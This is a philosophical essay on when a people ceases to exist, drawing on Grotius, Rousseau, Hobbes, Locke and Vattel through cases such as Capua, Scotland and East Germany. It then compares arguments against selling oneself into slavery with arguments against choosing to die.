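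In 343 BC the Samnites, a people from the hills, defeated the Campanians and trapped them inside their walls. Capua sent envoys to ask Rome for help, but the Roman senate refused because it had a treaty with the Samnites. As they had been instructed to do if Rome refused, the envoys replied that if Rome would not defend what belonged to Capua, it would surely defend what belonged to Rome. They then surrendered the people of Campania and the city of Capua, with its fields, its temples and "all things human and divine". The senators now felt bound in honour to protect Capua, and they sent envoys to tell the Samnites that it was Roman. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, an online history, notes that this is Livy's version. Livy was writing some three hundred years later.

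Capua went on much as before, though it would be hard to word a more complete gift. In 321 BC, when a defeated Roman army lay destitute by the road outside the city, the Capuans sent it clothes, arms and food and lent the consuls Capua's own insignia of office. Livy writes that "the senate and people" of Capua came out the next day, or soon after, to meet the Romans, whom he describes as their allies. Rome made the Capuans citizens without a vote in 338 or, more likely according to Key to Umbria, 334 BC, and they still had a senate more than a century later. Livy's *History of Rome* describes a local politician who schemed to control the senate but took care to save it, because he thought no commonwealth could be sound without one.

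Capua defected to Hannibal in 216 BC, and Rome besieged it. By 211 the city was starving. In *The History of Rome*, the senator Vibius Virrius warns his colleagues not to expect surrender to go as it once did. About twenty-seven of them dined with him, took poison and died before the gates opened. The Roman commander had more than fifty other senators beheaded, and Rome sold most of the remaining citizens as slaves.

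Some Romans wanted to destroy the city as well, but its land was among the best in Italy and the farmers needed somewhere to live. So the buildings stayed, and peasants, freedmen, small traders and craftsmen lived in them. They had no senate, assembly or magistrates, and Rome sent a judge each year. Capua kept its name, like Grotius's river, but Livy calls it a city in name only, whose inhabitants had no common interest and could not act together.

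Grotius presents Capua as a people that kept its personal liberty and lost its political power. Livy's account does not quite fit, because most of the original people were dead, enslaved or scattered, and the free residents were largely other people. Capua had therefore lost most of its members as well as its form. It is still an example of a town without a political body, but not of the same people losing that body and staying where they were.

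### Can Grotius keep the two apart?

Grotius cannot use consent to explain the difference between Capua giving itself away in 343 and Rome taking it by force in 211. He says in *On Empire Over the Conquered* that a voluntary surrender only gives up what force might have taken, and that a conqueror may leave a conquered people its rights as a state. A people can therefore survive conquest, and surrendering voluntarily can let someone else decide whether it continues to exist.

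Grotius also cannot rely on the distinction between a ruler who is head of this people and one who is head of another. In 343 BC Capua gave itself to the Roman people, which had its own head and its own affairs. By Grotius's rule about peoples that come under another people, Capua should have ended then. But he cites the surrender as a precedent for a people giving itself to a prince, and residents of Capua continued to elect magistrates and attend the senate for over a century afterwards.

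Brett says that, for Grotius, a people is equivalent to a state as long as it has not surrendered to alien rule. We could then say that Capua stopped being a state in 343 and stopped being a people in 211. This fits the history well, but not the chapter on how rights end, where Grotius says that peoples under another's authority lose the form of a people.

The real change between the two dates was in how much of Capua's government Rome left in place. After 343 the Capuans still filled offices and settled common business, though Rome could overrule them on anything important. The residents had neither offices nor common business after 211. Grotius can keep his two models apart if he says that a people lasts as long as its members still share some working institutions of their own. He comes close to this elsewhere when, as Brett reports, he holds that even a very sick state is still a state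 while it has laws and courts where its inhabitants and strangers can get justice.

On this revised account, a king can end a people by removing its institutions, just as a foreign army can. So a people does not survive absolute rule merely because the ruler is its own head. It survives if he leaves some of its common life alone, but a people that has given him everything has no right to insist on that, unless the grant includes such a right or the law of nature forbids him to destroy the people.

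### A representative, an agreement, or independence

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a different account of what makes a people one. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a crowd has no unity of its own and becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents all its members, each of whom has authorised that representative to act in their name. He attributes the crowd's unity to "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented".

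For Hobbes, having a sovereign is what makes a multitude a people, so no people exists before it has one. On this view, Rousseau's claim that a people dissolves itself by accepting a master is almost the reverse of the truth. If four million people authorised an AI system to act for them all, and if such a system can be a representative in Hobbes's sense, that act would make them a people, and they would cease to be a people when they lost the system. Hobbes says in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, that taking away the essential rights of sovereignty dissolves the commonwealth and returns everyone to a war of each against all. He was also less confident than Grotius that such bodies last, and says in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Common-Wealth* that nothing mortals make can be immortal.

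Hobbes's view clearly implies that the people of Capua ceased to exist in 211 BC, when its residents had no representative of their own. His view is harder to apply to the period without a king after a royal line ends. Poland's last Jagiellonian king died without an heir in 1572, and the nobility met, argued and elected a French prince the next year. Hobbes could reply that whoever has the right to choose the next king was sovereign all along. But then the Poles owed their unity partly to rules for acting together that did not depend on any one king being alive, which is close to what Grotius means by form.

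According to Locke, the members' agreement to act as one body holds a people together, and this agreement can survive the failure of a government. If a king stops enforcing the laws, or a legislature betrays the people's trust, the people may set up a new government. But if a conqueror breaks up the society, its government cannot survive.

This seems the most natural way to describe most revolutions. But Locke does not always keep society and government apart. He calls the legislature the soul that gives a commonwealth its life and unity, and says that dissolution and death follow when it is broken. Yet he also says that the people can replace it, which a dead society could not do. The most charitable reading is that the legislature keeps a society's common will working, and that the agreement to have a legislature can survive its loss for a while.

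Locke also discusses a ruler or legislature that hands its people over to a foreign power. He says this ends the government but not the society, because people formed the society to be free and live under its own laws, and they keep the right to start again. So if the first republic's parliament had acted alone in handing power to a foreign AI system, Locke would say that it had destroyed its own authority and that the citizens could choose a new legislature. This argument is harder to apply to a vote by the citizens themselves, since they cannot complain that somebody else gave them up.

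The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing about relations between states in *Of Nations Considered in Themselves* (1758), says that a people that has passed under another's dominion is no longer a state and can no longer appeal directly to the law of nations. He mentions Rome's so-called friends and allies, who had their own laws and magistrates but did not dare make war, form alliances or negotiate with other nations. Capua's position between its two surrenders was much like theirs.

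Vattel calls such a population a people but denies that it is a state. In his view, a state can pay tribute, do homage, join a permanent federation or accept a stronger neighbour's protection and remain a state, so long as it keeps the right to govern itself. Neuchâtel, in Switzerland, had the king of Prussia as its prince but could still let its men serve a power at war with him, provided the war was not about Neuchâtel.

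Vattel thinks a nation has a duty to preserve itself, but he derives that duty from the agreement among its members. They could lawfully dissolve the nation if they all agreed to, as Rousseau also thought. Vattel adds that they would be at fault if they did so without weighty reasons, and he doubts that everyone would ever consent unless they had to.

### Scotland and East Germany

Two modern cases are better tests of these accounts because they are gentler than Capua. In 1707 the parliaments of Scotland and England agreed to unite their countries under a single parliament of Great Britain. The Scottish parliament stopped meeting, and Scotland sent forty-five members to the new House of Commons, which had more than five hundred. Few Scots had a vote in the matter, and some rioted against it. But the treaty kept Scotland's courts and private law, and separate legislation protected its church.

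Grotius would call this a union in which each people shares its rights with the other. Hobbes would presumably say that the two peoples had become one because they now had one representative. In practice, the English parliament seemed to carry on with some extra members. In 1953 a Scottish judge, Lord Cooper, complained that lawyers talked as if nothing more had happened, and said he could not see why the new parliament should have inherited everything from England's parliament and nothing from Scotland's.

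When a Scottish parliament met again in 1999, the member who opened it announced that the parliament adjourned in 1707 was "hereby reconvened". Strictly speaking this was false, because Westminster had created a new body with limited powers. But the claim did not seem absurd, as a claim to reconvene the senate of Capua would have. Between 1707 and 1999 Scots had continued to share courts, laws, schools and a church assembly, all subject to Westminster. In 2014 the voters of Scotland voted against independence by about 55 per cent to 45. On the repaired version of Grotius, the Scots remained a people for three centuries without being sovereign. A stricter critic could say that only a nation with a shared culture survived, and that it did not become a political body again until 1999.

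East Germany left much less behind. In August 1990 its freely elected parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join the Federal Republic, and on 3 October the East German state ceased to exist. About sixteen million people came under West Germany's constitution. Most of the old central institutions closed. The five federal states in the east have their own parliaments, but no body acts for East Germans as a whole.

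The end of East Germany in 1990 is a clear example of Rousseau's remark that it is possible to kill a state without killing any of its members. Rousseau was writing about war, and arguing that victors have no right to kill people who have laid down their arms, but a peaceful vote can also end a state without killing anyone. It is less clear whether a people also ended in 1990. West Germany had always held that there was only one German people, and many marchers in the East agreed, changing their slogan from "We are the people" to "We are one people". But East Germans had shared their own laws, courts and government for forty years, which is roughly what Grotius's form requires, although they had little say in any of them.

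If an East German people did end, its members got votes in a larger republic that most of them had wanted to join. Losing a political body can therefore be quite harmless to its members if they enter another as equals, as the Albans were supposed to have done. The citizens of the first republic have no other body to enter as equals, unless the AI system's authority comes with one.

### Social death

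Grotius treats slavery as another way for a people to lose its form. *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson's comparison of slave societies across history, helps explain why selling people breaks their common life so thoroughly. Patterson argues that slaves were socially dead. Masters and the law recognised no binding tie between a slave and her parents, children or ancestors. He calls this natal alienation and treats it as part of what slavery is, along with violent domination and dishonour.

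A people renews itself because children take their parents' places. When Alexander sold the Thebans into slavery, buyers took them to separate households, where their children did not grow up as Thebans. Most of those sold may have lived for years, but no new generation of Thebans replaced them.

Patterson says that slaves, though socially dead, had families and communities but lacked recognition. The historian Vincent Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (2009), objects that scholars have too often treated social death as a description of how slaves actually lived, and that the idea hides their constant efforts to rebuild a common life. In Haiti, people who had been slaves defeated their masters and founded a state in 1804. They formed a new people rather than restoring the African peoples from which traders had taken them or their parents.

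The philosopher Claudia Card applied Patterson's idea of social death to genocide in *Genocide and Social Death* (2003). She argued that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murder. The victims lose the relationships, including those between generations, that gave their lives much of their meaning. On her view, genocide need not involve killing. The Genocide Convention of 1948 also counts acts other than killing as genocide, including imposing measures to prevent births and forcibly moving children to another group, if the intent is to destroy the group.

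The groups Card discusses are not always peoples in the political sense. The Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, many of which have never governed themselves. Such a group can suffer social death without having any sovereignty to lose. East Germans lost their state but kept their ties to their families, their friends and their dead. Social death is therefore different from the end of a people, but it helps explain why some peoples never come back after a conquest, even when many of their members survive.

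Neither imaginary republic fits the idea well. Citizens under AI rule still raise their own children and bury their own parents, so they have not been cut off from either. Citizens of the childless republic do prevent births, but they all agreed to it, so nothing is imposed on anyone. They keep all their existing ties. Having no descendants may be a great loss, but no master inflicts it on them.

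### Three losses

In these cases, a people can lose its self-government, its political body or its population, three losses that the phrase "the end of a people" tends to conflate.

A people loses its self-government when somebody else has the highest right to decide for it. If Grotius is right, the Romans lost theirs under the emperors but remained a people. They still had a common law and common offices, and power could return to them. The Scots gave up separate self-government in 1707 but kept enough of a common life to ask for some of that self-government back.

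A people loses its political body when its members no longer have any means of acting as one, as in Capua after 211 BC. This can happen whether they are slaves or contented voters in a bigger country. They can found a people again, but the longer they wait and the fewer institutions and memories they still share, the less reason there is to call it the same people.

A people loses its population when its members die and nobody takes their places, as in Plato's story of Atlantis.

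Grotius and Rousseau disagree about whether a people can permanently lose all of its self-government and still remain a political body. Capua's history partly supports both. The city surrendered everything to Rome and its people survived, so the words of a grant do not by themselves dissolve a people. But they survived because Rome left them a senate with some business to do, and when Rome took these away, the people ceased to exist. Rousseau could say that after the surrender the Capuans still decided things together, whatever their envoys had promised.

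The childless republic loses the same things in a different order. It has no master, and its assembly keeps meeting for decades after the vote, with fewer people each year. It governs itself until too few citizens remain to be a people. After that, by Grotius's rule, the last of them hold the town hall only as private co-owners.

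## Why objections to selling oneself may not reach ending oneself

Grotius's rules determine who owns the town hall once a people has died out, but not whether the people had any right to die out. Grotius and Rousseau both reasoned from one person's case to a people's, so a useful first question is whether the reasons against selling oneself into slavery are also reasons against choosing to die.

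A fair comparison needs the same motive in both cases. Marta sold herself into slavery for a sum that went to her sister. Suppose the sister is ill and the money pays for her cure. Suppose instead that the sister needs a new heart, Marta's is the only match, and a surgeon is willing to transplant it, and Marta dies. In both cases Marta is sane, well informed and under no pressure, and her sister recovers. People who are sure that the slave contract is void may be much less sure what to say about the heart donation.

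Survivor arguments are objections that hold only if someone goes on living under the arrangement. They are hard to apply to Marta giving up her heart, because she does not survive the operation and so cannot be mistreated afterward. Title arguments may apply whether or not she survives, because their premise is that she never had the right to dispose of herself.

### What can a slave claim?

One of Rousseau's arguments against slavery applies whatever the price. He imagines a contract with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other. The master may demand anything, so the slave can never hold him to anything. If the slave did have a right against the master, that right would belong to the master, like everything else the slave has. The master would then have a right against himself, which makes no sense. Rousseau assumes that an agreement binds people only if each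 can claim something from the other, so he concludes that this contract binds nobody.

Walter Block, an economist who thinks people should be free to sell themselves, considers a master who pays a million dollars for a slave and then orders him to return the money. Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, answers that the slave could already have given the money to his sick child's doctor, or that the contract could forbid that order. As Block admits, a slave who can hold his master to a clause is not fully a slave, so relying on the clause would concede part of Rousseau's point. Paying in advance is the better answer, because if Marta's sister has the money before the slavery begins, the bargain was not empty when Marta made it.

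Rousseau could then ask why Marta should obey the buyer for the rest of her life when he no longer owes her anything. The buyer could answer that he paid her, and that a lender can still demand repayment after the borrower has spent the loan. But a borrower owes a fixed amount and can finish paying it, while Marta owes whatever her master decides. Rousseau's argument works best against an unlimited obligation on someone who can claim nothing in return. The Marta who gives her heart also can't claim anything after the operation, but she has no such obligation because nobody gives her orders.

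In the same chapter, Rousseau says that to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man, because taking all liberty from someone's will takes all morality from his acts. This is false of actual slaves, who went on making moral choices, often at great risk. Perhaps Rousseau means that the contract is supposed to let the master decide everything the slave does, so that she goes on acting with no say in her acts. That objection may not apply to a woman who ends her life, since she no longer acts.

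Taken literally, however, "renouncing being a man" describes death better than slavery. If Rousseau thinks we have a duty to remain human beings, his objection applies to the heart as well. He would then have to explain where that duty comes from, and his chapter on slavery doesn't.

### A contract that cancels itself

Kant, in *Household Right*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), gives an argument close to Rousseau's. We can set it out in four steps:

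1. Only a person can have a duty to keep a contract.
2. Someone who gives up her whole freedom for another's advantage ceases to be a person.
3. So once the contract takes effect, she has no duty to keep it.
4. A contract that frees the very party it was supposed to bind contradicts itself and is void.

Later in the book Kant argues more briefly that nobody can bind himself to slavery, because he would cease to be a person and only a person can make a contract. This version is weaker, because an act can end the status required to perform it without contradiction. Where the law allows only one spouse, for example, a woman must be unmarried to marry, but she doesn't have to stay unmarried to keep her vows. A contract to become a slave is contradictory only because it is supposed to go on binding the slave, who must remain a person to owe anyone obedience.

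Kant's four-step argument therefore gives no reason against Marta's gift of her heart. She has to be a person only until the operation, and she is. She has no promise to keep afterwards. Even if she had signed a contract for someone to kill her next week, she would still be a person who could owe things until he did it. Such a contract may well be void, but not because of the contradiction Kant describes.

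Kant's immediate subject was household servants, who he says may hire themselves out only for a definite period. Elsewhere he adds that the work must be definite too, since a master entitled to use a servant's powers at will might drive him to despair and death, as planters had done to enslaved people on the sugar islands. Lu-Adler (2024), in *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right*, points out that Kant uses the enslaved people as a warning about contracts between free citizens and does not say that their enslavement was unjust. On her reading, Kant's argument starts from someone who already has a citizen's legal standing and cannot sign it away, though he thought a criminal could lose that standing and become another man's property.

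Loriaux, in *Kant on Civil Subordination and Duties to Self*, instead reads the ban on voluntary slavery as a title argument. A human being has no property in himself, so he cannot dispose of himself as he pleases or let others do so. Loriaux is writing about servitude, but if Marta doesn't own herself, it is hard to see how she could be entitled to give the surgeon her heart, any more than to sell a life of service. Whether Kant's objection to slavery also applies to death depends on which reading is right.

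### The day she changes her mind

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard gave a simpler survivor argument, in a passage that Block quotes. Rothbard says a man can hire out his labour but cannot rid himself of his will, which may change. While he obeys willingly, he is not a slave. Once he wants to leave and his master keeps him by force, he is a slave, but not voluntarily. Rothbard concludes that "voluntary slavery" is a contradiction in terms.

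Block replies that the slavery is still voluntary, because the slave took the money and signed a contract that let his master whip him for disobedience. The contract gives the master a right over the slave's body, so what the slave later wants doesn't matter. This sounds brutal, but a borrower must also repay a loan she regrets, just as Marta had to keep her promise to drive her neighbour to hospital. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty lets people commit their future selves, and later regret does not undo the commitment. His example is young adults who take up smoking although they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

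But the law must enforce much more under a slavery contract than under a loan. A lender who sues gets his money, and the borrower still runs the rest of her life, whereas Marta's owner controls everything she does, every day. If she runs away after twenty years, the police have to bring her back against her will because of a contract she signed in her twenties. Block thinks her signature is enough to justify this, while Rothbard thinks it cannot make what happens to her now voluntary.

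The Marta who gives her heart can change her mind at any time before the operation, and the surgeon must then stop. After the operation she will be dead, so nobody will ever have to force her to do anything.

One of Block's examples is a problem for anyone who objects to selling oneself because the seller may later change her mind. He reports a suggestion by a fellow libertarian, Stephan Kinsella, that a future pill might turn people into automatons with no will of their own. Suppose Marta takes it on the day she sells herself. She will never want to leave, so nobody will have to overrule her, yet her situation seems worse than it was without the pill. A defender of the survivor argument can say that the pill in effect killed Marta and left a body that works for her master, which makes her sale more like donating her heart. But suppose a milder pill left her recognisably Marta and only made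 her content to obey. Anyone who objects to that must have a reason other than her master overruling her.

### Free not to be free

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill generally wants to let adults make their own mistakes, but he makes an exception for slave contracts. He argues that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person should be "free not to be free". In his view, we leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of regard for his liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him make that choice.

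This reasoning does not mention masters, and someone who chooses to die also gives up all future use of her liberty in a single act. Daniel Avila therefore quotes Mill in *Suicide and the Alienated Life*, a First Things essay against assisted suicide. He also quotes Daniel Callahan, who says that letting another person kill us is the most radical way to relinquish our sovereignty, "not just one more way of exercising it".

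One reply on Mill's behalf is that slavery, unlike death, leaves someone who can be overruled. Mill gives this reply some support when he adds that we can no longer presume in favour of the slave's position as we could if he were staying in it voluntarily. This remark concerns someone who still exists and might want to leave, so it doesn't apply to the dead.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on why we value liberty. Suppose we want people to have as much free choice over their lives as possible. If Marta has forty years ahead of her, she loses forty years of choices whether she sells herself or donates her heart. She might even do better as a slave, since her owner could free her. Mill's argument then counts at least as heavily against death as against slavery. But suppose we value liberty because nobody should rule another person against her will. Then slavery is a lasting wrong, and Marta's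 death is not a wrong of that kind.

An example in the same chapter of *On Liberty* slightly favours the second view. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the man might fall but isn't certain to, Mill thinks we should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child or not in his right mind. Crossing could cost the man all his future liberty, so if Mill mainly wanted to preserve as much liberty as possible, he would have had reason to stop people from running grave risks for trivial reasons. However, this man hopes to reach the other side, so we can't tell from the example what Mill would do about someone who wanted to fall.

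The reply about overruling also has a limit. Murder leaves nobody to overrule, but we don't think that makes it less wrong. The victim refused and lost the rest of her life, and both facts count even though she is no longer there to complain. Marta consented, so only the loss of the rest of her life counts in her case.

### Giving up life but not the right to it

In his lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) tries to show that a person can have an inalienable right to life and still choose to die. He begins by asking whether life itself or the right to it is inalienable. He sets suicide aside because it raises the further puzzle of whether anyone can violate her own rights.

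If life itself is inalienable, we have a duty to go on living. Feinberg calls such a right mandatory, because it leaves its holder only one permitted course. A child, for example, has a right to go to school but also has to go. Most adult rights are discretionary, so others must let the holder choose. A right to go to Boston is also a right to stay at home. If the right to life is discretionary, it includes a right to die, and a person can exercise it by choosing either to live or to die.

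Feinberg then shows that someone can give up a thing without giving up the right to it. A man who gives away all his goods and lives by begging can still acquire property tomorrow. If he had renounced the right to own anything, he could use things but never own them again. Another man locks himself in a room, throws away the key and has his meals delivered at nine each morning. If he wants to come out at ten, he must wait twenty-three hours for the next delivery, but he never loses his right to liberty. A man who sells himself as a slave for a million dollars loses that right for good, if the law upholds the sale.

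Feinberg admits that life is different, since nobody can give it up temporarily. He therefore invents two cases. In the first, a community holds a yearly rite in which armed volunteers hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Each gives up the protection of his right to life for that hour, and the survivors then regain it. In the second, a man contracts, for money paid to others, to let someone kill him whenever that person likes. He can still own property, travel and perhaps die of old age, but he has no claim to mercy.

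The man who signs this contract has relinquished his right to life. A patient who asks for euthanasia still has hers, because she can change her mind at any point until she dies. She has released someone from the duty not to kill her, which is one way of using her right. Feinberg accepts that duties to others, such as children who depend on her, may forbid her to use it this way. Apart from such cases, he says, she exercises her discretion when she waives the right, whereas she would abandon that discretion if she alienated it.

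His contract to be killed resembles slavery much more closely than death does. The man who signs it may live for decades at someone else's mercy, so survivor arguments apply fully. They would also apply to Marta if she had promised the surgeon her heart on whatever day he chose to collect it, with no right to refuse.

An obvious objection to Feinberg is that death ends all discretion as finally as slavery does. After the operation, Marta has no choices left and can never get any back. It looks like a trick to say that she kept her right until she died, when she used that right to cause her death.

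Feinberg could answer that Marta is never alive without the right, whereas a slave would lack it every day until she died or her master freed her. A man who spends his last coin uses his right to spend money without giving it up. Similarly, Marta never relinquished her right to life, which ends because she is gone.

This is consistent, but whether it is convincing depends on why the right should be inalienable. If the reason is that no living person should be without a say over her own life, Marta's death doesn't violate it. But her death does destroy what the rule was meant to protect if the reason is that her power of choice is so valuable. Similarly, a shopkeeper who promises never to turn a customer away doesn't break the promise by closing for good, but her customers may feel that they have lost what it was for.

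The survivor arguments still apply in part when a person lives past the point at which her choice to die can be reversed. Suppose Marta chooses a procedure that will kill her in the evening and that nobody can reverse after noon. If she wants to live at two o'clock, then for a few hours there is a survivor who regrets the choice, and she has a grievance that a patient who can stop at any moment never has. The citizens of the childless republic are in a similar position once the youngest are too old to have children. Marta's position still differs from a slave's, because nobody has acquired a right over her. A doctor who found a remedy could use it at once, while someone who helped a slave escape would infringe the owner's rights.

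### Whose life is it to give?

Locke argued against voluntary slavery on the principle that nobody can give away more power than he has. He says nobody has power over his own life, so nobody can give someone else the power to take it at will. Slavery in Locke's strict sense includes that power, so nobody can consent to it. As Avila explains, Locke thought that God made us and that we are bound to preserve ourselves.

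On this argument, selling oneself is wrong because ending oneself is wrong. Locke accepts that the ancient Hebrews and others sold themselves, but says they sold themselves only into drudgery. Their masters could not kill them and had to free a servant whose eye or tooth they destroyed. If Marta's contract gave her buyer no power over her life and limbs, Locke's rule about gifts would give little reason to reject it, but would still rule out the surgeon.

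Locke then considers a man who has forfeited his life by some crime and serves the person entitled to kill him. Whenever this man finds slavery worse than death, Locke says, he can resist his master and so bring on himself "the death he desires". This is surprising, because Locke denies that anyone may take his own life. The slave resists in order to die, even if, as Locke might reply, the master already has the right to kill him and the resistance merely gives the master a reason to use it. If the slave may do this, Locke cannot think it always wrong to seek death. His objection must be to killing, or letting someone else kill, without the right to do so.

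Grotius treats life and liberty in the opposite way from Feinberg. In *The Right of Killing Enemies, in Just War*, he argues that nobody can give another person a right over his own life, because God gave human beings dominion over the earth but kept for himself the right to dispose of human life. Grotius is discussing whether an army may kill hostages when the state that handed them over breaks its word. He says people once thought it could because they believed that everyone had the same right over his life as over his property and had passed that right to the state.

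An earlier chapter of the same work, on the seizure of people and goods for a ruler's debts, includes the heading *Vitam non obligari*, "life is not pledged" (de Groot, *De iure belli ac pacis*, Latin text, 1939 edition).

Yet Grotius's argument about peoples began with the claim that any man may make himself a slave. Together, the two claims mean that Marta may sell her liberty but may not give anyone a right over her life. Grotius does not mention suicide in the passage on hostages, though his reason seems to cover it. Avila quotes another remark, in which Grotius says that life, body, freedom and honour belong so essentially to one man that they could not belong to another. That would rule out selling one's liberty too, and it is hard to see how he could hold both views.

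Anyone who doubts that God owns us will want a different reason. Feinberg finds it peculiar to call life a gift if nobody can decline it or give it back. He also reports Thomas Aquinas's view that a person who kills himself wrongs God, just as someone who kills a slave wrongs the slave's master. As the comparison shows, such arguments have the uncomfortable implication that Marta cannot sell herself because she already belongs to somebody else.

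In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tries to explain why suicide is wrong without appealing to an owner. He argues that a man who kills himself destroys the subject of morality in his own person, and so does all he can to remove morality, which is an end in itself, from the world. The man also treats himself as a mere means to some purpose of his own, and claims a freedom from all obligation that nobody could be authorised to take. Kant counts even giving away a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's jaw as partial self-murder, so he would certainly have forbidden giving away one's heart. He also tells his readers not to become the vassals of other men, so his duties to oneself count against slavery as well.

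Marta has these duties while she is deciding, so they don't depend on her surviving. But it isn't clear that she would break them. Her obligations end when she dies, as everyone's do, which is different from claiming to be exempt from them. If we care about morality's existence in the world, the heart saves her sister, who is a moral subject too. Kant would refuse to weigh one sister against the other, because he thinks a person has a worth beyond any price. His case then depends on the charge that Marta treats herself as a mere means, and it is hard to be sure that this is true of a woman who dies to save someone she loves.

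Kant did not think that a good person values life above everything. In his discussion of punishment, he imagines a court offering the Scottish rebels of 1745, such as Lord Balmerino, a choice between death and penal servitude for life. He says the man of honour would choose death and the knave would choose servitude. The example suggests that he saw lifelong servitude as a worse fate than death for a decent man. This does not contradict his view that it is wrong to escape servitude by suicide, because accepting a death sentence is not suicide.

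### What if liberty can be sold after all?

Block rejects the idea of an inalienable right. He argues that if I can't sell something, I don't really own it. His main example is a poor man whose child will die without a million-dollar treatment. A rich man would pay that sum for a slave whom he could order about and even kill, and the father would gladly accept, because he values his child's life above his own liberty. But if the law lets slaves run away, nobody will pay for one, and the child will die.

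Block names Robert Nozick as the only other libertarian he knows of who agrees with him. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick says that a person may do anything to himself, or let someone else do it, unless he owes it to a third party not to. He rejects Locke's view that a person cannot permit someone else to kill him. On Nozick's view, Marta may sell herself or donate her heart, and both cases raise the same question of right.

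The father's case is a serious one, because the people who refuse to enforce his contract are not offering to pay for the treatment. But the comparison to ordinary property is flawed. Marta can walk away from a house she has sold, but if she sells herself, she has to be there every time the buyer uses what he bought. Block's rule about ownership does not account for this difference, which is what survivor arguments are mainly about.

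Feinberg describes a more cautious version of Block's view. Perhaps a person can give up any right if her choice is fully voluntary, but the state can never be sure enough that it is. A court could then refuse to enforce slave contracts without claiming that liberty is inalienable in principle.

This argument from doubt may be stronger against death than against slavery. According to Arneson, Feinberg thought that the standard of voluntariness should be higher when the harm is larger or harder to reverse. Death is harder to reverse than slavery. On the other hand, the surgeon can check that Marta still consents on the morning of the operation, while the buyer wants a contract so that he never needs to get consent again.

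Another of Avila's objections to assisted suicide is that a law letting terminally ill people choose death changes the legal position of everyone who is terminally ill, including those who never wanted the choice. A law that recognised slave contracts would likewise make everyone saleable. This objection is on behalf of other people, who do survive.

| Argument | Does it count against slavery? | Does it count against chosen death? | Why |
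|---|---|---|---|
| A slave can claim nothing from the master | Yes | No | The dead have nobody to obey |
| The contract turns a person into a thing | Yes | No | No promise has to bind her after death |
| She may change her mind | Yes | Hardly, if she can stop until the end | Nobody has to force her afterwards |
| Liberty should not destroy its own future use | Yes | Yes | Both end all later choices |
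| Nobody should rule another against her will | Yes | No | Death leaves nobody to rule |
| She may waive her right to life but not relinquish it | Yes | No | She has the right as long as she lives |
| We cannot be sure that she consents | Yes | Yes, perhaps more strongly | Death is harder to reverse |
| Nobody can give a power over life that he lacks | Only if the master may kill | Yes | Her life was never hers to give |
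| God reserved life but left liberty to us | No | Yes | She owns her liberty but not her life |
| She has a duty to respect the humanity in herself | Yes | Yes | The duty applies when she decides |
| The law would change everyone's status | Yes | Yes | Other people live under the law |
| Whoever owns herself may dispose of herself | No | No | Her consent settles both cases |

Suppose that only the survivor arguments are sound. Then Marta cannot bind herself to forty years of obedience to save her sister, but she may give up those forty years by dying to save her. Ending herself is then easier to justify than selling herself, although she seems to lose more by dying. As a slave she could still talk to her sister, enjoy a fine day and hope that her owner would free her.

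Some people will accept this result. They can say that survivor arguments are about what others may do to Marta after she has chosen, and were never meant to measure how much she loses. A buyer needs a justification each time he drags her back by force, while the surgeon needs one only once, when she can still refuse.

Others will think this result is mistaken. To rule out the gift of the heart as firmly as the sale, they need either a title argument that doesn't depend on God's ownership of us or a reason why so great a loss should outweigh Marta's own decision. Grotius took the opposite view, allowing the sale but denying that anyone could give away a life.

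## From one person to a people: dissenters, children and the unborn

If Marta's life and liberty were hers to dispose of, she needed nobody else's agreement to sell herself or donate her heart. A people can never decide as one person does, because some of its members will disagree with the rest, others are too young to decide, and, if it lasts, most of those who will ever belong to it are not yet alive. Ending it therefore always affects members who have not consented. So even if a person may die for her sister but may not enslave herself for her, it does not follow that a people may end itself but may not give itself a master.

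Having many members could make it harder for a people to justify ending itself, because more individuals can refuse. But a people, unlike a person, can end itself without anyone dying early, if its members have no children.

### Parents cannot sign for their children

Grotius's argument begins with a man who makes himself a slave. Rousseau replies that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. They are born free, and only they may dispose of their liberty. Until they are old enough to decide, their father may accept conditions on their behalf for their safety and welfare, but he may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions. An absolute government would therefore be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be absolute.

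This argument applies even if we grant Grotius that all the citizens who voted for the AI system were sane, got a fair return and bound themselves. A girl born the day after the vote made no such bargain. At eighteen, she has the same claim to decide for herself that her parents had before they voted.

Rousseau speaks of generations, but people come of age every day, so it is unclear when a new generation should vote. Thomas Jefferson proposed an answer in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive on any day would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no constitution should last longer than that without fresh consent. With modern lifespans the figure would be nearer thirty. By Jefferson's rule, a people could appoint a ruler for two or three decades but not permanently.

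Grotius considered the unborn in a chapter on how people lose rights through long silence. He argued that a royal family that lets its claim to a throne lapse can lose it for descendants who do not yet exist, because someone who does not exist has no rights, just as a thing that does not exist has no qualities. He concluded that a people does the unborn no injury if it changes its mind about who should rule. By the same reasoning, it seems, a people could give away its self-government before its grandchildren were born.

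The reasoning is convincing for a throne. A prince's claim to reign comes from the people's will, so if they withdraw the claim before he is born, he never has it. Likewise, a child whose parents sold the family farm before she was born cannot complain that it isn't hers.

Grotius would presumably say that self-government is like the farm, since it belonged to the people as a body and the child keeps her personal liberty. But the sale of a farm only leaves her without it, while a transfer of sovereignty also puts her under a duty to obey the new ruler. She can object to a duty that others imposed on her without claiming that she had any rights before birth.

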